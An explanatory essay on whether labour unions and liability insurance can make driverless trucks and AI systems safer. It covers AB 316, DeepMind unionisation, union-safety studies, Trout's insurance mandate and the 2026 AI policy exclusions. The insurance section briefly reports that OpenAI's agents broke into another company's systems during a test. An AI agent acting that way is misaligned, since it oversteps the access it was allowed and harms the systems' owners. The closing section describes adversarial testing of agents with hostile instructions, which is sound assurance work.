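The Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, have fought driverless trucks mostly in state legislatures, because the companies that develop these trucks have no contract with the union. In 2023 California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained human aboard every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

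The union argued that driverless trucks would put drivers out of work, which is likely if the trucks succeed, however safe they are. It also argued that a human aboard would prevent crashes that software alone would cause, and could deal with a fire or a burst tyre. AB 316 combined the two issues by calling for a state report, at least five years after testing began, on how the technology affected both public safety and employment in trucking.

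The union can point to real failures. In April 2022 a self-driving truck operated by TuSimple swerved left on an Arizona highway and hit a concrete barrier. The crash shows that the software could fail dangerously, but because a safety driver was aboard, it does not show that a human can always catch the failure in time. Ten days after the 2023 veto, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. The state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened.

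The best data against requiring a human driver come from taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the comparison depends on estimates of human crash rates, but the gap is too large to explain away easily. It makes requiring a human in every robotaxi hard to defend on safety grounds.

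Results for taxis on city streets don't show whether a 36-tonne truck is safe at motorway speed. Aurora, which began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, had covered only about 100,000 driverless miles by that October. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet must drive to show, from deaths alone, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, a fleet that is exactly as dangerous has a chance of *e*^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death. Crashes involving large trucks kill about 1.7 people per 100 million truck miles, so a truck fleet would need roughly 175 million.

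Neither side could therefore prove its case with data on deaths. Injuries are more common, so injury data would provide an answer sooner. In April 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed rules that would require heavy trucks to complete 500,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next.

In May 2025, weeks after Aurora launched its driverless trucks, the truck maker PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said the observer would not drive. PACCAR could get this without a law because Aurora depended on PACCAR's trucks.

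### Staff of AI companies

Workers who build AI can object to a system before anyone outside the company uses it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the principles were company policy, which employees could not enforce, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

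In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had unsuccessfully petitioned its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google says it still believes that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Even a successful petition might have changed little, because the Pentagon reached similar agreements with six other AI companies (Semafor, 2026, *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize*). Anthropic refused such terms, and some employees of rival companies later supported it in court.

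By then a union drive was under way at Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI laboratory. It began after Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge. In a May 2026 vote of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind, 98% of those voting chose to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily, and talks through a conciliation service failed to satisfy the staff. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition in Britain, to clear the way for a ballot of about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED.

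Even if the unions win the ballot, they may not get to bargain over military work. The organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that could automate killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports DeepMind's argument that the law would let them negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company is largely right about the default rules. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything more needs its agreement. British law also protects strikes only if they mainly concern matters such as working conditions or duties. A demand to let individuals refuse certain tasks fits that definition better than a demand that Google cancel a contract with an army.

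Staff have made more progress on their freedom to speak. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts and disclosed a clause in her employment agreement that barred her from criticising the company for life. Other staff said the clause could silence warnings about AI risks, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving. That assurance is probably more useful for public safety than a pay deal would be, since regulators and journalists often learn of a laboratory's failures from former staff.

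AI researchers are hard to replace, so they could have considerable influence by striking or threatening to resign. They won't necessarily use it to make companies more cautious. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board was responsible for holding the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, and within days it agreed to reinstate him.

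### What studies of unions and safety found before AI

Researchers were studying whether unions reduce harm long before any contract mentioned AI. The strongest results for workers come from mining. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size. Union mines had roughly 15 to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 30 to 80% fewer deaths. They also reported more minor injuries, probably because union miners were more willing to report them. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no such benefit, so a union doesn't guarantee a safer mine.

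Hospitals are a closer parallel to AI than mines are, because nurses who make a hospital safer protect other people, while miners who make a mine safer protect themselves. *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality* (Ash and Seago, 2004) found that heart-attack deaths in California hospitals were 5.5% lower where nurses had a union, after adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals. However, better-run hospitals might be more likely to have unions, and the adjustment may not account for that.

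Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016), in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, followed California hospitals before and after union elections between 1996 and 2005. Hospitals where the union won had better results on 12 of 13 outcomes that nursing is likely to affect, such as lung failure, than hospitals where it lost. The largest changes came in the year of unionisation. They also found that union drives tended to start in hospitals where care was getting worse, so a simple comparison may understate what unions achieve.

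Strikes can also do harm, which should be weighed against these gains. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2012) matched nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004 with hospital records. Patients admitted during a strike were about 18% more likely to die in hospital than similar patients admitted to the same hospitals at other times. A strike lasts days or weeks, whereas a union may improve care for years, so patients could still benefit overall. But it is fair to ask whether the clause won by a strike over AI will prevent more harm than the strike causes.

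Bad relations between a company and its union can also hurt people far from the workplace. Krueger and Mas (2004) found in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* that Firestone tyres made at Decatur, Illinois, during a bitter labour dispute in the mid-1990s failed more often than those made there before or after it, or at the company's other plants. Failures were most common among tyres made around when the company demanded concessions and when returning strikers worked alongside their replacements.

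None of this research involves AI. If nurses' unions help patients mainly by winning more staff, a contract clause about AI won't have the same effect. If they help mainly because union nurses can report a danger without fear of losing their jobs, the benefit should extend to AI, since hospitals need people who will report when a tool is wrong.

### When the machine is safer

A union can cite safety to keep out a safer machine. Railway unions did something like this when diesel locomotives replaced steam. Firemen no longer had boilers to tend, but the union argued that trains still needed them as second lookouts. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let the railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. Waymo's figures suggest that requiring human drivers in place of robotaxis could do harm, because each trip would carry a higher risk of injury. Passengers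 and pedestrians, who have no vote in the union, would bear that risk.

Unions can fairly reply that companies have interests too. Cruise stood to lose its permits when it failed to be open about its crash, and a company that sells driverless trucks gains from declaring them ready early. A union's motive doesn't make its evidence false, and its members sometimes know things that nobody else does. If a nurse says a tool graded her calls wrongly, the hospital can check the recordings.

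The wording of a clause can show which interest it serves. A permanent requirement to keep a human in every truck would protect jobs regardless of the crash data. If the requirement ended once a fleet met a published injury standard, it would protect the public, and would protect drivers' jobs only until then. AB 316 fell between the two, because it provided for a review that would consider employment as well as safety.

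It also helps when a separate agreement protects jobs. Kaiser's unions already had one that shields workers from layoffs when technology changes, and Kochan and colleagues think this is partly why the AI negotiators said so little about job security. The negotiators could spend their time on clinical judgment, patients' data and who gets to see a project early. Truck drivers have no comparable guarantee, so they have to rely on safety rules to protect their jobs.

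## How insurance can make a company more careful

Insurers have a more obvious reason than unions to want fewer accidents, because they pay for them. Some legal scholars and economists think insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer has to estimate a company's losses before agreeing to cover them, and it can then charge a dangerous company more or insist that it change. Government inspectors could do similar work, but the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of a 2012 paper by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that regulators have no special advantage in information and that nobody pays them by results.

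Benjamin Franklin helped to found a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, credits such insurance with rewarding safe building and punishing reckless building, and argues that insurance can do the same for AI. All three would gain if it did, since Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and Trout works there.

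### An insurer's tools

Risk-based premiums give a company a discount for being careful. They can work well when the insurer sees what the customer does. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that drivers in one American study became 30% safer when they let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount.

A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. A hospital with a $1 million deductible still has a reason to prevent small errors by its triage software, but much less reason to care whether a large error costs $10 million or $100 million, because it pays $1 million either way.

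Insurers can also set conditions of cover, such as a rule that a nurse must check the software's rankings. A condition can work even if the insurer doesn't know how much it reduces the risk, as long as the precaution is useful and the insurer finds out whether the customer follows it. Inspections help insurers find out, but they cost money, so insurers mostly inspect large customers.

Refusing to insure a company hurts it most when it cannot trade without cover. AI developers, for example, can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber policies. But the company doesn't learn from a refusal what it needs to fix. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) criticizes the AI exclusions that insurers added in 2026 for this reason, calling the practice "regulating by withdrawal".

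After an accident, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms. This threat encourages companies to keep their promises, but if a company has no money of its own, refusing to pay may hurt the victims more than the company.

Some insurers try to make a whole activity safer. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists research and work with public regulators among seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers.

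### Moral hazard and judgment-proofness

Most of these tools exist because insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. An insurer that did nothing about it would make accidents more likely. The private-regulator theory therefore holds only if customers end up more careful than they would have been without insurance. Showing that insurers inspect customers and set conditions doesn't prove this.

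Insurance can make a company more careful if it was too careless to begin with. One common cause of such carelessness is being judgment-proof, or having too few assets to pay for the harm one could cause. A court can order a bankrupt company to pay any sum, but the victims will get only what is left.

Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $0.5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve the risk. This would cut the expected harm by $5 million a year but the firm's expected loss by only $0.25 million, so the firm doesn't buy the safeguard.

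Now suppose the law requires the firm to insure against the full $1 billion. If the insurer charges according to risk, the premium is $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it, ignoring overheads and profit. The firm then spends $2 million on the safeguard and saves $5 million in premiums.

| Situation | Firm's yearly cost without the safeguard | Firm's yearly cost with the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
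|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.5 million | $2.25 million | No |
| Compulsory cover, flat premium | $10 million | $12 million | No |
| Compulsory cover, risk-based premium | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| No insurance, but $2 billion in assets | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |

A flat premium doesn't make the firm more careful, because the firm pays $10 million whatever it does. It even removes the small incentive the firm had before, since the insurer now bears the $50 million loss too. Victims would at least be compensated, so a flat-rate mandate can be worth having even though it doesn't improve safety.

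Voluntary cover fails because the firm won't buy it. Full cover would cost $10 million a year but protect the firm from an expected loss of only $0.5 million. A cheaper policy with a $50 million limit would be useless, since an accident would still leave the firm owing far more than it could pay.

The size of the compulsory policy also matters. If the law required only $100 million of cover, the safeguard would cut the premium by $0.5 million, and the firm would still refuse to pay $2 million for it. On these figures, the law has to require about $350 million of cover before the safeguard pays for itself. Under full cover, the insurer can price the safeguard roughly, because the true reduction in risk is worth $5 million and any discount above $2 million is enough to persuade the firm to buy it.

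The last row of the table is the reason to be cautious about the theory. A firm with $2 billion would buy the safeguard without insurance, because it would have to pay for the whole accident itself. Perfectly priced insurance would not change that decision, and badly priced insurance would make the firm less careful.

A firm also has more to lose than its assets, because bankruptcy would end its future profits. The firm in the example would buy the safeguard unprompted if it valued its survival at more than $400 million, as a fast-growing start-up might. But a start-up may think it is much more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than by causing an accident, and spend its money on competing instead.

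### Why insurance needs liability

The example assumes that a court would make the firm pay for all the harm. If the victims could recover only a tenth of it, the risk-based premium would fall to $1 million, and the safeguard would again cost more than it saved. If they could recover nothing, the firm would have no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state panel's draft, makes this objection to the panel's suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

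Lawmakers have done little to strengthen AI liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable for some disasters. The law he signed a year later focuses on disclosure and caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Ordinary negligence law still applies to AI companies, but victims usually have to prove that a company was careless.

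Stricter liability would give insurers more risk to price, but it might also make cover very expensive. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could raise insurance costs and so harm the people it is supposed to protect.

Insurance can't help with harm beyond what any policy will pay. Once a disaster is large enough to exhaust the insurance and bankrupt the company, the company loses no more money if the disaster is even larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts could impose them after smaller accidents, when the company can still pay, to penalize it for having risked a much larger one.

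### Trout's framework and his mandate

Trout first asks what makes companies in an industry careless before they have insurance, since insurers can improve matters only if something is wrong. Trout then asks whether insurers will do enough to correct the problem and to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

He expects little at the first step for ordinary product faults. If a chatbot keeps inventing answers, its developer loses customers, so it has a reason to fix the fault whether or not anyone sues. Outsiders hurt by a catastrophe can't punish the company by leaving, because they never chose its product. In a mild example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Disasters are also rare enough for managers to ignore, particularly if they expect to leave before one happens.

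Research on pollution insurance gives this distinction some support. Insurance had a weak effect on frequent, small releases or made companies more careless about them, but it seems to have reduced the harm from rare, large ones, such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

Trout had argued that the main problem with AI developers was that they might be unable to pay the damages a court awarded against them, but he changed his mind in his 2025 analysis. He estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much themselves. He thinks a bill of that size could bankrupt many of the start-ups, although Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors.

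He thinks other pressures now matter more. Developers are racing for customers, and safety research that prevents a rare disaster doesn't attract many. Rivals can copy the research, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. One company's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Start-up founders also tend to be optimists.

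At the second step, Trout expects insurers to work hardest when they cover a few large companies for large sums. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. He also favours specialised insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their customers. A mutual's customers keep the savings when there are fewer accidents, and each has a reason to watch the others.

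He therefore proposes mandatory insurance only for the few developers of the most capable models, and only against named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover, and the insurer could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The developer could not use a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures only its parent, because a captive would not assess the risk independently and would have no incentive to slow its owner down.

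Private insurers won't offer this by themselves. Trout's contacts thought a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10% of the limit each year, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit. He expects no offers above about $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed, he would have the government make insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

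*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also supports compulsory AI insurance, with premiums tied to safety standards. Trout proposes a narrower mandate and warns that a broad one with low coverage limits would achieve little. His employer, AIUC, specialises in AI insurance and would probably benefit from any law requiring it. His proposal doesn't obviously serve the company, though, because AIUC now covers small and medium product faults, and he thinks that market needs no mandate. He also says that AIUC did not fund the research.

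### The case against

In 2022, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged the whole theory that insurance can make companies more careful. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care, but they think most of this effort only limits carelessness that insurance itself causes. If insurance makes a company 20% more careless and the insurer's inspections undo half of that, the inspections have helped, but the public is still worse off than if the company had no insurance.

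Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can offer a lower price because it didn't pay for the improvement. If all risks fell sharply, companies might also buy less insurance. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers even have a reason to keep risks high. That seems too strong as a general claim, given the car insurers' record on airbags, but the problem of losing customers to competitors is real. Abraham and Schwarcz make an exception for specialised insurers, which they think can be quite effective.

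Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, apply the criticism to AI. Driverless cars may suit insurers, because crashes are public and frequent enough to model. But companies don't have to report most failures of chatbots and AI agents, and sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved. Insurers mostly lack the staff to examine an AI system, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

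Schwarcz and Wolff fear that insurers will reduce their customers' liability without reducing the danger. An insurer saves the same amount whether its customer prevents an accident or prevents the victims from proving who caused it. Trout agrees that this is the worst way for the system to fail. He proposes strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness, so lawyers would have less to argue about.

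His answer on pricing is weaker. He concedes that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and might set premiums by crude measures such as the size of the business. Crude premiums would at least make risky products more expensive, so companies would release fewer of them. But in the worked example, the firm with the flat premium never buys the safeguard. Insurers could also require safeguards as a condition of cover, if they knew which ones to require.

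### What cyber insurers changed

Cyber insurance, which insurers have sold for more than two decades, is the kind of insurance that looks most like AI insurance. It has changed what companies do, because many insurers require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code sent to a phone. According to Tech Policy Press, such measures became standard because insurers worried about unpredictable attacks.

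It is unclear how much safer this made companies. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers mostly check security with long questionnaires, which miss how a company has set up its safeguards. Brokers and customers resist anything more intrusive. Most premiums depend on revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often pays no less. Insurers have also learned little from their own claims, because the lawyers they send after an attack sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, in case the record has to be disclosed in a lawsuit.

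Payments may even have encouraged attackers. When insurers pay ransoms, as Avraham and Porat point out, the money helps hackers to finance further attacks.

Trout replies that insurers priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only 32.4% of premiums. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which life insurers had planned for but cyber insurers had not. That explanation is incomplete, since Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic. An insurer can also profit from careless customers if it charges them enough. The figures show that insurers can survive catastrophic risks, which matters if a government wants them to cover AI, but provide almost no evidence about safety.

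Both sides would probably welcome more reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require AI companies to report incidents, because voluntary reporting left cyber insurers short of data for twenty years. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) predicts that disclosure rules will let insurers price a wider range of AI risks.

### What nuclear insurers changed

Nuclear power is the best precedent for compulsory cover. In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and no insurer would sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy cover and capped their liability. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that private insurers created in response, says an operator must buy as much liability cover as private insurers will sell. That is now $500 million for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on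 Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators share the cost of a larger accident, which brings the total cover above $16 billion.

Nuclear insurers behave much more like regulators than cyber insurers do. Their pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge where it finds more risk. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the government's inspectors. The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. An official report had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with actual accidents and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

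But the pool had been insuring plants for two decades when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Nobody knows whether there would have been more such accidents without the pool. The larger changes came afterwards, when the operators realised that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

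This example, Trout's favourite, shows that an insurer can attach financial consequences to safety inspections. It is less clear evidence of what liability insurance does, because the mutual covers the operators' own losses, such as damage to their plants, and companies have always had a reason to protect their own property. The shared fund for harm to the public, which Congress added in 1975, collects most of its money only after an accident. Trout notes that it prompted no comparable effort among operators in the years before Three Mile Island.

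The nuclear insurers also worked alongside a strong regulator. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the system as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence, and the industry's institute has relied on that power. When the managers of one company ignored the institute's criticism, it passed damaging information to the commission, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. AI developers don't need a federal licence, so an AI mutual would have to rely on its power to raise premiums or cancel cover. A developer that lost its cover would have to stop only if the government enforced the insurance mandate.

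## How insurers have treated AI risk since 2025

For years, ordinary liability policies held by American businesses could pay when AI software contributed to an injury, because nothing in them mentioned AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers dislike it because they never charged for the risk and have few past losses to base a price on. They also fear that a single fault could lead to mass claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted camera system on a production line that passes thousands of defective units before anyone notices.

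Since 2025, insurers have begun to mention AI explicitly, mostly to exclude it, although there is now a small market for AI cover.

### The three standard exclusions

Many American insurers build their liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published a set of optional forms that exclude generative AI from coverage. Insurers have been able to attach these forms, called endorsements, to their policies since January 2026.

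Three of the forms concern commercial general liability insurance, which most businesses carry. Coverage A pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Businesses can also buy separate cover for harm that a product causes after its sale, or that a builder's work causes after completion.

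| Form | What it removes | A loss the insurer might refuse to pay |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B for harm arising out of generative AI | A passer-by is hurt when scaffolding collapses because of an error in AI-written calculations |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate products and completed-work cover | A deck built from an AI-assisted design collapses a year after the builder finished it |

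These forms don't affect purely financial losses, such as a customer's wasted fare after a chatbot misstates a refund rule, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover them. A patient's claim against a hospital would usually go to the hospital's malpractice insurer, whose policies use different wording.

ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. This definition clearly includes chatbots, but it may not include the camera system in Lyons's example, which only sorts parts, unless a court counts "pass" as a response. The forms may therefore fail to exclude some of the mass losses that insurers say they fear.

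### How far "arising out of" may reach

American courts have often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, requiring some causal link but not a main cause. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI could therefore cost a business its cover even if AI played only a small part in a job. For example, the exclusion could apply if a contractor used AI for one estimate that contributed to a later accident, even if the rest of the job was done conventionally, according to Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, quoted by Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* points out that the exclusions cover third-party tools too.

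In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher describes an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer could argue that the AI exclusion applies even if the contractor's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. An insurer that wanted safer buildings could have excluded only unreviewed drawings, but the standard forms do not distinguish between reviewed and unreviewed ones.

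Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies on professional liability and claims against company directors, applies to all AI, which it defines to include any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that many companies have used such software for years.

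Courts may not accept these readings. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog that takes the customers' side, points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Courts have sometimes ruled that a policy applied when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If any part of a lawsuit might fall within the policy, the insurer generally has to pay to defend all of it. Courts also resist exclusions so broad that the policy covers almost nothing. This argument should get stronger as AI spreads, because an exclusion read literally would leave a business that uses AI everywhere with hardly any insurance.

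The new AI exclusions could even help customers with older policies. A general liability policy usually pays for harm that happened while it was in force, even if the victim sues years later. Customers can argue that insurers would not have needed an AI exclusion in 2026 if their 2023 policies had already excluded AI.

No leading case has settled these questions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, said so in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), and in December Lyons still described the disputes as yet to come.

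### What 2,369 records show

Most insurers must file new policy wording with state regulators. By April 2026, W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Trades Coverage searched the filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Insurers began filing a month after ISO published the forms, and the monthly number peaked at 413 in February.

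The headline of that second article by Rosanes refers to thousands of policies, but the figure counts filings. A filing in force allows an insurer to add the exclusion to its policies but does not require it to, so one filing might affect no customers or a hundred thousand. An insurer that files one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia adds 50 to the count, so about 47 insurers could have produced the whole total.

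Some of the filings may be precautionary. AIG said it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Smart Insurance AI (2026), a blog relaying a Financial Times report. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

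The count could also understate how much cover has been lost, because insurers in the surplus lines market, which takes risks that ordinary insurers decline, generally don't have to file their wording. Some of them excluded AI before the ISO forms existed. Nobody has published a reliable number of businesses that have lost cover.

### The argument over broad exclusions

In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, criticised broad AI exclusions, saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that much AI risk is an old risk in a new form, and that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If a lorry crashes after software planned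 its route and a tired driver missed a sign, insurer and customer could argue for years over whether the crash arose out of AI.

Marsh earns its money by finding cover for businesses, so it has reason to dislike exclusions, but Doyle's point about claims is fair. Gallagher counted a 137% rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2024 and 2025. That is a weaker reason for insurers to withdraw than it seems, because patent and copyright disputes together made up about 23% of the cases, and ordinary general liability insurance pays for few of those. The standard exclusions also remove cover for bodily injury, where insurers have seen much less litigation.

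Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk they don't understand "might just walk away" from the customer. A contractor with a policy that excludes AI is better off than one with no policy. This argument works best if the contractor can buy the missing cover elsewhere. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, separate cyber insurance was already on sale. For generative AI, however, Rosanes found no replacement from an "admitted" insurer, one licensed by a state that usually protects customers if the insurer fails. Specialists do sell AI cover, but mostly outside that system.

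### Buying cover for AI

Some policies now promise to pay for AI losses. Erin Kenneally, who runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to help insurers price AI risk, called them "usually pretty narrow" and said their limits can be low for the risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). These policies mostly suit frequent, modest losses. Sellers rarely publish prices, which depend on the customer.

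Insurers differ widely in what they ask customers to prove. Testudo, a start-up that sells through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Big “I”, it covers injury, property damage, defamation, leaked data and financial loss caused by AI output. Testudo promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but leaves the insurer knowing little about how carefully the customer uses AI. It would not insure AI developers, or companies that customise AI models for sale. Its co-founder George Lewin-Smith, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. The September report that most policies were silent on AI suggests that he was wrong.

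Armilla, another specialist at Lloyd's, tests a system before insuring it against getting worse. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that its policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer would not be enough for a payout. The customer therefore needs a record of how well the system worked when the policy began.

AIUC, the AI insurance company where Trout works, ties its cover to AIUC-1, a standard it published in July 2025. The standard applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its six parts deal with data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some requirements are organisational, such as naming who is responsible for the system and planning what to do after a harmful output. Others limit what the agent can do, for instance by blocking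 unsafe use of connected software.

An approved auditor checks the company's evidence. Testers attack the agent with hostile instructions and look for invented answers, leaked data and harmful output. The certificate lasts a year, but the standard calls for new tests at least every three months because an agent can change whenever its supplier updates the underlying model. AIUC can use the results to decide whether to insure the agent and on what terms. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its agents in this way, after thousands of simulated attacks and failures.

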